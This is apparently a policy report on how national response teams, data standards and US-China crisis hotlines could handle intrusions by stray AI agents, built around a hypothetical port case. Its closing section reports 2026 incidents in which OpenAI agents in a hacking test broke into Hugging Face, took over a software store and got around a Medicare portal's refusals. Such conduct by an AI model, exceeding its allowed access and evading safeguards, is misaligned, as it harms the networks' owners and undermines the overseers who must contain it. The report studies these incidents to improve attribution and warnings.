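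### What CERTs exchange

Incident response teams share malware samples and signs of intrusion, such as internet addresses and file hashes. They also ask for help shutting down servers and domain names. Coordination Center for TLD RU's *310 domain names blocked in March* reports that registrars received 353 requests in one month from the security firm Group-IB, half of them about sites connected with malware. The registrars blocked 314 of the names, then restored four whose owners had fixed the problem. A registrar can block a name without knowing who set up the site or why.

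CERTs have good reasons to avoid naming culprits. They can usually stop an intrusion without knowing who is behind it. Victims report incidents more readily if they don't expect to end up in a diplomatic dispute, and a foreign CERT is unlikely to answer questions if its answers may become evidence against its own government. But some teams do name them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency, blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. In December 2024, China's national team, CNCERT, accused US intelligence of attacking two Chinese organisations.

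Under a voluntary norm that UN experts agreed in 2015, states should not harm the systems of another state's authorised response teams (CERTs) or use their own teams "to engage in malicious international activity". The norm does not forbid CERTs from making accusations, but in 2021 UN experts asked governments not to politicise their teams and to respect their independence (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025, *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*).

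Dominioni and Hinkel questioned staff from twelve national teams, including those of Russia, Canada and Japan. They found that lack of trust is the most persistent obstacle and is worse between countries than within them. Some governments refuse to let their CERT work with countries whose foreign policy they oppose. When staff who know their foreign counterparts leave, their team loses the relationship. Some teams answer a request only if the incident is spreading to their own users. A team in B with that policy would not help the port, because the agent is doing no damage in B. B might not have a national team at all. In August 2025, 96% of European states had one, but only 43% of those in Oceania.

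If B's CERT did cooperate, A's CERT could send it the intruder's address on day 4. B's CERT could ask the internet provider which customer was using it, and the firm might recognise its own agent within a day or two instead of on day 15. The UN's directory of contacts could help the two teams find each other. But B's CERT might then have the firm switch off the agent and close the case, while A's ministers went on suspecting B's government. Dominioni and Hinkel recommend a direct channel between each national CERT and its foreign ministry. That would help here, but it would also bring the CERT closer to politics, which might make foreign teams trust it less.

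### FIRST and its suspended members

Many CERTs know one another through FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It formed in 1990, after the Wank worm spread through American government networks. FIRST runs conferences, training and working groups in which members discuss threats, and maintains some of the standards they use, but it does not investigate incidents. It had 492 teams from 92 countries in 2019, and more than 820 from over 110 countries by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its members include government teams and those of companies such as Google and Samsung.

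The Chinese company Huawei joined FIRST in 2010. In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on a list that barred it from doing business with American companies. FIRST suspended Huawei that September, which ended its access to the working groups and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. FIRST is registered in the United States and must follow American export rules, and it was unclear whether information shared among members might count as a restricted export of technology (Council on Foreign Relations, 2019). FIRST did not accuse Huawei's team of misusing anything, and told FierceTelecom that it regretted the decision and wanted companies like Huawei to be able to take part.

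FIRST called the suspension temporary, but the directory of TF-CSIRT, a European forum of response teams, still lists Huawei as "No Member" of FIRST since 2 September 2019. TF-CSIRT has twice declined to accredit Huawei's team, in 2020 and 2024. In the meantime, Huawei joined the CERT organisation of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation with sponsorship from the United Arab Emirates' team, according to Security MEA's *Huawei becomes the first global ICT play to officially join the OIC-CERT*.

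After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, FIRST suspended Russian and Belarusian members. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision undermined the trust the security community depends on, but did not give FIRST's reasons. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan American publication that accuses FIRST of serving US intelligence, says FIRST presented the suspensions as sanctions. Citing the Russian newspaper RBC, it names the central bank's response team and the national team RU-CERT among those affected. It also says FIRST spared companies that had moved to the United States or Europe.

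The Russian teams' current status is less clear than Huawei's. TF-CSIRT suspended RU-CERT's accreditation on 28 February 2022, and its directory shows no change since. RU-CERT's entry there also lists it as a full member of FIRST since 2002, but this may be out of date. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has announced that its own response team has joined FIRST.

FIRST's members had some reason for caution. A team that learns of an unpatched weakness in Ukrainian power stations could come under pressure to tell its government, and few companies can refuse their government in wartime. But the suspensions cut off the contacts that would be most useful in a crisis between rivals. Kaspersky, for example, had exposed the Equation group, which Western firms had less incentive to look for. Suspended teams can still write to other teams directly, but no longer meet them in the working groups, where much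 of the trust develops.

### Conficker, and teams that still meet

Rivals have cooperated well when nobody had to accept blame. The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and eventually reached millions. Every day, each infected machine calculated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them one by one for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one. Researchers worked out the formula for the list and could then predict each day's names.

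Microsoft and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed a coalition that became the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked the domain names the Conficker worm generated before the worm's author could use them. The group included American security firms and, because some of the names ended in .cn, China's domain registry, CNNIC. A new version of the worm then generated 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred national domains, so the group had to recruit registries all over the world. It largely succeeded in blocking the names, but the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and many owners never cleaned their computers.

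The group did this without establishing who had written the worm. The worm was harming both China and the United States, and China's registry could join without implying anything about either country's responsibility. B would have much less reason to help with an AI agent in one port's network.

Some response teams in the region have kept cooperating despite political tension. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea work together under a 2011 agreement, and all three belong to APCERT, the association of Asia-Pacific response teams. FIRST scheduled a joint meeting with APCERT for November 2026 in Busan, with the South Korean team as host.

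### One intrusion in six standards

Teams that trust each other still need to describe an intrusion in the same way. STIX is a machine-readable format for these descriptions. It has separate objects for indicators, malware, groups of related intrusions and the people behind them, and it records the links between these objects. TAXII is the protocol for sending STIX records between organisations.

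The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains, is a set of labels that show how far recipients may share information. TLP:RED restricts it to the individual recipients, and TLP:CLEAR lets them share it with anyone. Between these, AMBER+STRICT allows sharing only within the recipient's organisation, AMBER adds the organisation's clients, and GREEN allows sharing within the security community. In October 2026 FIRST added optional examples of how to use the labels. The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own.

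ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, numbers the techniques intruders use. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) is the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis. It assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence is. Under the directive, analysts should not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence.

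Security firms give names to groups of intruders. CrowdStrike's "Bear", as in Fancy Bear, means Russia, and Microsoft's "Typhoon", as in Salt Typhoon, means China. In June 2025 the two companies announced that they had matched their names for more than 80 groups, and that Google and Palo Alto Networks would join the effort. Each company keeps its own names, but a reader can now look up which ones refer to the same group.

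Suppose the AI agent entered the port's network with a reused staff password, scanned it for other machines and copied some files to an address in B. The port's CERT could record this as follows.

| Standard | What the record would contain on day 4 |
|---|---|
| STIX | An indicator for the address in B, the times of the connections and an unnamed group of related activity |
| TAXII | Nothing about the intrusion itself; it delivers the STIX record to B's CERT |
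| TLP | AMBER, so that B's CERT may forward the record to the firm |
| ATT&CK | T1078 (valid accounts), T1046 (network service discovery) and T1005 (data from local system) |
| ICD 203 | "The traffic very likely came from a network in B." In a separate sentence: "We have low confidence in any judgment about who directed it." |
| Group names | A provisional label, because the activity matches no known group |

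The choice of TLP label could affect how quickly anyone connects the intrusion to the firm. If the port chose AMBER+STRICT out of caution, B's CERT would have to ask permission before showing the firm the record. Under AMBER, B's CERT could show it immediately, because AMBER allows sharing with clients, and a national CERT's clients include the organisations it serves.

### From data to a culprit

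None of these standards includes a method for identifying a culprit from the record. In STIX, an analyst can link a group of intrusions to a named actor with a relationship called "attributed-to", and can mark someone as the director or sponsor of an operation. But STIX has no rule about how much evidence either requires, so two CERTs could send each other valid records that attribute the same intrusion to different governments.

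The confidence scales do not match well either. STIX has a confidence field that runs from 0 to 100, and its conversion table places ICD 203's probability words on that scale, starting "almost certain" at 90 instead of 95. But ICD 203 keeps probability and confidence separate, so a recipient who sees "92" cannot tell whether the sender meant that the conclusion was very probable or that the evidence was very good.

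STIX also makes it easier to blame a government than to clear one, because it has no relationship meaning "not attributed to". A CERT that wanted to record B's innocence could write a free-text note or, if someone had already formally accused B, use STIX's "opinion" object to disagree. STIX does let a CERT revoke its own mistaken record and automatically send the correction to all subscribers. Governments do less to correct the record when they accuse the wrong country.

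In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, Droz and Stauffacher (2018) offered the ICT for Peace Foundation's peer-review network as a remedy for the lack of a common method. Its members would analyse an incident separately under the same guidelines, and at least the other members should be able to replicate every published analysis. Droz sits on FIRST's board and knows how response teams work, but he and Stauffacher left open how the network would use confidential information. In the port case, this gap would matter less if the firm shared its logs with every member.

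FIRST has since worked more on vocabulary than on method. In September 2026, its threat intelligence group published a white paper, *What is CTI?*, which defines the field's terms and calls for more consistent terminology and training. This should reduce misunderstandings, but analysts who agree on the definitions can still reach different conclusions about who was responsible for an incident.

FIRST's network security group has also warned about residential proxies, software that relays other people's traffic through household devices, almost always without the owners' knowledge. If the port's record pointed to such a device in B, B's CERT would find a family's router and might need several more requests to reach the firm.

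### A chain of custody that rivals accept

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when they held it and what they did to it. Police use one to show a court that nobody has tampered with the evidence. CERTs usually have less time because their job is to get the victim working again, and cleaning an infected machine can destroy evidence. A STIX record can include a file's hash and the time when someone observed it, but it has no standard fields for who copied the original, what tools they used or where the original is now.

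An international standard, ISO/IEC 27037, gives guidelines for identifying, collecting and preserving digital evidence. If the port and the firm both followed it, investigators would have fewer grounds to complain about careless handling. But the guidelines depend on trust in the people who collect the evidence, and CERTs have no mandate to arrange the kind of continuous cross-checking that the MH17 team used.

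The two sides could take a modest precaution against altered logs without creating a new institution. On day 4 the port could calculate hashes of its logs and send them to B's CERT. Once the firm had found its own logs, it could send their hashes to A's CERT. Neither side would have to reveal what its logs contained. If they later exchanged the full logs, the hashes would expose any changes made after the hashes were calculated, but not earlier ones, so it would be best to exchange hashes early.

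The UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, requires its parties to be able to order companies to preserve data quickly. Russia and China both signed it. Such an order could stop the firm from deleting its logs. But the hacking offences in the convention require intent, so if B's officials already believed the agent had strayed by accident, they might say there was no crime to investigate.

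### Human or agent

The standards have no agreed way to separate an AI agent from a human operator, which is their most obvious gap for incidents like the port's. STIX defines a threat actor as a person, group or organisation believed to have malicious intent. Its suggested types include criminals, spies, terrorists and nation states. The closest type to a stray agent is "insider-accidental", but the agent was not an insider at the port. STIX also lists "agent" as a role, but it means somebody who carries out attacks for themselves or for someone else. An analyst could record the AI agent as an identity of the class "system", but this would not show whether it had followed its instructions.

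ATT&CK would give the same three numbers whether a person or an AI agent had entered the port. That is reasonable for defenders, who have to block the technique in either case. The catalogue is also based on behaviour that someone has already seen. PR3TACK, a project presented at FIRST's 2026 conference, lists techniques that attackers could plausibly use but that nobody has yet seen them use. It may help defenders prepare for unfamiliar behaviour by agents, but it still describes only what an adversary might do.

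The brief on AI that FIRST's policy group publicised in July 2026 focuses on how quickly advanced capabilities will spread and on organisations too poor to defend themselves. FIRST's March 2027 meeting in Amsterdam is more relevant to shared forensic standards because it will cover forensics in AI environments.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on Web Bot Auth, a way for automated programs to cryptographically sign their requests to websites. If the firm's agent had signed its traffic, the port could have identified the operator on day 4. But an agent that logs in with somebody else's password may not be using a channel that carries the signature, and an operator with bad intentions would leave the signature out.

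CERTs could fill part of the gap because STIX allows users to add fields. A short extension could record whether the operator was a person, an AI agent or unknown; who was running the agent; what it had been told to do; and how the sender knew. On day 4, the port could truthfully enter only "unknown". The firm could complete the rest from the agent's session logs, if it had kept them. Recipients would need to see whether the port or the firm had filled in each field, because a state that wanted to disguise an attack would have a reason to enter "AI agent" and "accident".

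## Crisis hotlines between rivals, from nuclear risk centres to the AI incident channel

An emergency response team in country B can tell its counterpart in country A where an intrusion came from, but it has no authority to assure A's ministers that B is not attacking them. Rival governments have set up hotlines for such assurances since the 1960s. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to add one for AI incidents. By late November they had published very little about how it would work.

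### Notices about missiles and nuclear accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments installed a direct text link for their leaders the following year. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless. This agreement is a useful precedent for AI incidents because it settled in advance what should trigger a message and who should send it. The sender did not first have to show that nobody had ordered the incident.

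For more routine messages, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. Their staff work around the clock and exchange written notifications in agreed formats over dedicated links. They pass messages to the responsible officials and do not negotiate. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.

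The recipient can check a launch notice with its own satellites and radars. If a missile rises from the announced place on the announced day, the recipient is less likely to mistake it for an attack. A government that sent false notices would soon lose credibility.

### The cyber links of 2013 and the message of 2016

At a summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin announced three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would regularly share technical signs of malicious activity that seemed to come from each other's territory. Either government could send a formal inquiry about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, though the governments published no deadline for a reply. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to a deputy secretary of Russia's Security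 Council over a secure voice line.

The best-known use of the inquiry link came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, when the Obama administration messaged Russia about its election interference. American officials later told reporters that the administration had used the message to warn Russia to stop and to point out that international law applies to cyber operations.

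The message had no obvious effect. The United States had already accused Russia publicly on 7 October, so the message was a warning, not a request for facts. Russia kept denying involvement, and WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen e-mails until just before the vote. Obama said in December that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after he confronted Putin in person, but that confrontation took place in early September, almost two months before the message. The link let Washington deliver a formal warning that Moscow could not claim to have missed, but it did not lead to a joint investigation or an agreed account of what had happened.

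### Chinese hotlines and the suspension of 2022

When China promised the United States in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, the two governments also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. They created a hotline for disputes over those requests, run by American homeland security and justice officials and China's Ministry of Public Security. A police hotline is better suited to a request for a suspect's records than to a crisis in which one country's generals think the other has attacked a port, because the officials who answer may not know what their own military is doing.

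The military lines have been unreliable. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The countries agreed that November to restore the suspended channel, but UA.News describes later contacts as limited.

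Military officials from the United States and China are trying again to improve how they communicate in a crisis. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention more quickly. A working group on the subject met there on 2 and 3 November. This was its fourth meeting, according to a Chinese defence spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army. According to the American statement, reported in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Neither side's public account of the meeting mentions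 AI or gives details of a new line.

| Link | Who is at each end | What it carries | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch notices, 1988 | US State Department; Russian Defence Ministry | A written notice in an agreed format | At least 24 hours before launch |
| CERT exchange, 2013 | US and Russian response teams | Technical signs of malicious activity | Regularly; no published deadline |
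| Cyber inquiries, 2013 | The same centres as for missile launches | Formal questions about serious incidents | Staff on duty at all hours; no published deadline for a reply |
| Cyber voice line, 2013 | White House cybersecurity coordinator; deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Conversation during a crisis | At once, if both officials answer |
| US–Chinese cybercrime hotline, 2015 | US homeland security and justice officials; Chinese Ministry of Public Security | Disputes over requests for help | "Timely" answers to the requests |
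| AI incident channel, 2026 | Not announced | Alerts about serious incidents | Not announced |

### How the AI incident channel came about

The AI channel came out of talks between economic officials. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

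By September, AI agents had broken into outside networks without orders, and a warning system had become more urgent. American and Chinese economic officials met in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel at these meetings. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, had also agreed to establish the AI dialogue and had already held its first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

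The White House announced late on 25 September that the countries had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed the next day that they would establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The two texts probably cover the same systems, though neither defines an incident. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026".

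Bessent suggested that later talks could cover procedures for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

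Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, carried by The Straits Times).

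The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both militaries kept this promise, an AI agent would be less likely to start a major attack. But the promise does not cover an agent that a private firm is testing, and it gives neither government a way to report one. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue between Bessent and He as a place to notify each other of AI threats, but does not report that the channel had opened. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

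### What the governments have and have not published

The governments have published only general phrases about what would trigger a warning. The original announcements refer to "incidents". Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about "serious" incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has published a list of examples, a minimum level of harm or a time limit. In comments to AFP carried in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

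Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He lead the dialogue but cannot monitor the channel around the clock, so they would need to appoint others. Neither government has named the office that will run the channel or announced whether it will be a telephone line, a secure text link or an e-mail address.

The two governments have published nothing about what evidence a warning should include. It might have to include logs, or a single sentence might be enough. They have also not said publicly whether the recipient has a right to ask questions or what either side should do after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private, but a company in either country cannot yet know which incidents its government would want to report.

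### What analysts want from the channel

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

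The port example supports Triolo's order of work. B's government cannot warn A about an agent it doesn't know about, and the firm does not connect its agent with the port until day 15. If B's law required the firm to report within a day, A could have a warning on day 16. Without such a law, the firm might spend weeks taking legal advice, and no warning would go through the channel while both governments believed it was working.

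But even a strict reporting law would not help on day 10, when A is considering retaliation and needs a way to ask B a question. The 1971 nuclear agreement mostly relied on the side with the faulty weapon to give notice, whereas the 2013 cyber link let either side ask questions. The channel Bessent describes resembles the nuclear agreement, since each side would warn the other about its own models. If the channel also carried inquiries, A could ask on day 4 whether anyone in B recognised the intruder's address. A can already ask through its CERT or the UN's directory of contacts, but neither was designed specifically for AI or is backed by a deal between the two leaders.

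Analysts differ on the threshold. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's test, B might never report the agent at the port, which only scanned the network and copied some files. Under Triolo's test, B would have to report it, but the two governments might also exchange many messages about trivial intrusions. A better threshold for preventing a crisis might consider how suspicious the incident looks, because an agent that copies a few files from a naval port can do more political damage than one that crashes an online shop.

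Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Officials could use these categories to decide whom to call, but they may not know on the first day which one applies. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems should reach both leaders quickly. Technical staff would need a fast way to reach the people around the president, and perhaps a link with the military working group, which meets separately. An earlier article in China-US Focus suggested that future AI safety talks might include defence departments, but economic officials run the current dialogue.

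Other analysts have lower expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, but he still valued the dialogue as a way to build confidence. A would not learn from such a conversation who had entered its port, but the officials involved would at least know one another's names and telephone numbers.

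### Whether the channel would survive a quarrel

Hotlines are most useful when relations are bad, which is also when governments tend to suspend them, as China did in 2022. A change of government can also end a channel. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed.

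The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Chinese agencies for science, economic planning, the internet and industry took part in support. In 2026 the trade negotiators took over. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which helps, but the change also exposes the channel to trade disputes. A government that wanted to protest about chips could easily cancel a meeting on AI with the same officials. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027.

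Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. A full account of an AI accident could reveal an unfixed weakness in the model or the victim's network. If one government used a warning to plan an attack, or leaked it to embarrass a company, the other would probably stop sending warnings. Public embarrassment is a real risk, as Bessent showed when he told CNBC the day after the summit that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models.

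When Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. That agreement was separate from the treaty in dispute and gave permanent staff a routine job. The AI channel might last longer if it too had its own agreement and staff, and a regular exchange of minor notices. This is only one case, though, and Russia had an unusually strong reason to stop the United States from mistaking a test for a nuclear attack.

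### From a notice to checkable evidence

Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warn that countries could easily misinterpret cyber incidents involving AI as intentional escalation. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". But he thought it was unclear how, if AI agents entered one country's sensitive infrastructure, the other government would assure it that no deliberate attack was under way.

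A secure line can deliver a notice quickly, but it doesn't make the notice easier to check. If B says "One of our companies' agents entered your port by accident," A has only B's word for it. The recipient of a missile notice can confirm the launch by satellite, but satellites can't show why an AI agent entered a network. The message therefore has to include details that A can compare with its own records. In the port case, B could send a message like this on day 15, when the firm finds the match.

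| Part of the message | Draft wording | What A could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | "An AI agent run by a software firm in B entered the port's network. It used the address and times listed below." | The port's records of connections |
| Actions | "It logged in with a staff password, scanned for other machines and copied the listed files." | The port's logs, if they are complete |
| Current state | "The firm stopped the agent at 09:40 today. We do not know whether it left any software behind." | Whether the connections have ended, and a search of the port's network |
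| Cause | "The firm was testing its own products. It does not yet know why the agent left the test." | Nothing without the firm's logs |
| Government role | "We have found no official order. We have asked the interior ministry but not yet the intelligence service." | Nothing directly |
| Preservation | "We have ordered the firm to keep its logs, and we attach their hashes." | Later, whether anyone changed the logs after today |
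| Next contact | "We will report again within 24 hours. Our technical contact is listed below." | Whether B does so |

The list of files would be especially useful if A had not already told B which files were missing. Police often withhold a detail of a crime to help them recognise a genuine confession, and A could do the same in its first inquiry. A match would show that B had probably found the right agent, but not that the agent had acted without orders, because B would also know the file names if its own intelligence service had sent the agent.

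B should not declare on day 15 that no government was involved, because investigators do not reach that conclusion until day 36, and then only with moderate confidence. If B gave a firm denial and later had to correct it, A would have reason to doubt everything else in the message. B can instead name the ministries it has and has not asked. This is less reassuring at first, but B can add to the list in each later report.

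B should also reply before it can fill in every row. If A sent an inquiry on day 4, B could reply the same day that it did not recognise the intrusion, was asking its AI companies to check and preserve their records, and would report again within 24 hours. On day 10, A's ministers would still not know who was in the port's network, but they would have six daily reports from B and a named official to call before deciding whether to retaliate.

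## The AI agent intrusions and the US outages of 2026

The port in country A is invented, but in June and July 2026 OpenAI's agents entered real networks without orders. Published records show when the victims and the company found out. A run of outages in the United States in November raised a different problem, because officials ruled out an attack before they could explain what had gone wrong.

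### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found each other

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when they broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI puts the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The intrusion ended on Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier, begins on 9 July because it includes steps the agents took earlier on other companies' systems.

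Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alerts were slower that weekend. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work. The staff switched to an openly available Chinese model on their own machines and finished in hours.

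By 16 July, Hugging Face could tell the public that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but it could not say whose agent it was. It thought the intruder might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without safeguards. In both cases, it assumed the attacker had acted deliberately. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next four days would have been dangerous if suspicion had fallen on a foreign government.

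OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but the technical report is later and more detailed. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the operator, were now in contact, but neither knew that the other held the evidence it lacked.

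Accounts of when OpenAI discovered its role give either 19 or 20 July, because it noticed a problem on the first date and recognised its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on the second. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that afternoon, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

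OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the date of the discovery was still not public a week later.

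OpenAI could have acted much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning its research network. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the store. The responders shut it down and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the leak at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The report itself concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

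### The Medicare portal

In Australia, the victim missed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI itself later found. The agent was researching public spending on medicine when it tried to use a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent got around the refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records.

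Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timing from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages the government released in parliament on 23 November. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to review old test and training runs. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August.

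OpenAI then waited 29 days before e-mailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The e-mail went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The total delay was 83 days in Australian time. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84, because the first date is American and the second Australian.

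| Interval | Hugging Face (day 0 is 11 July) | Medicare portal (day 0 is 19 June in Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Day 2 at the latest: Hugging Face cuts off the agents | Day 54 at the latest: OpenAI finds the intrusion in its own records |
| Connecting | Day 9: the two companies match credentials | Day 54 for OpenAI; day 84 for Services Australia, which reads the e-mail |
| Judging | Day 10: OpenAI publishes its first account; day 46: outside researchers report | From day 87: Services Australia checks OpenAI's claims |
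| Accepting | Day 10: Hugging Face's chief executive accepts that there was no malice | Day 97: the prime minister publicly attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's agent |

The table shows when each stage ended, except for the Australian checks, where only the start is clear. Hugging Face lost most of its time connecting the intrusion to an operator. Australia lost the most time in detection, followed by the company's four weeks of silence. Acceptance was comparatively easy in both cases because Hugging Face and OpenAI are American companies and Australia is an American ally.

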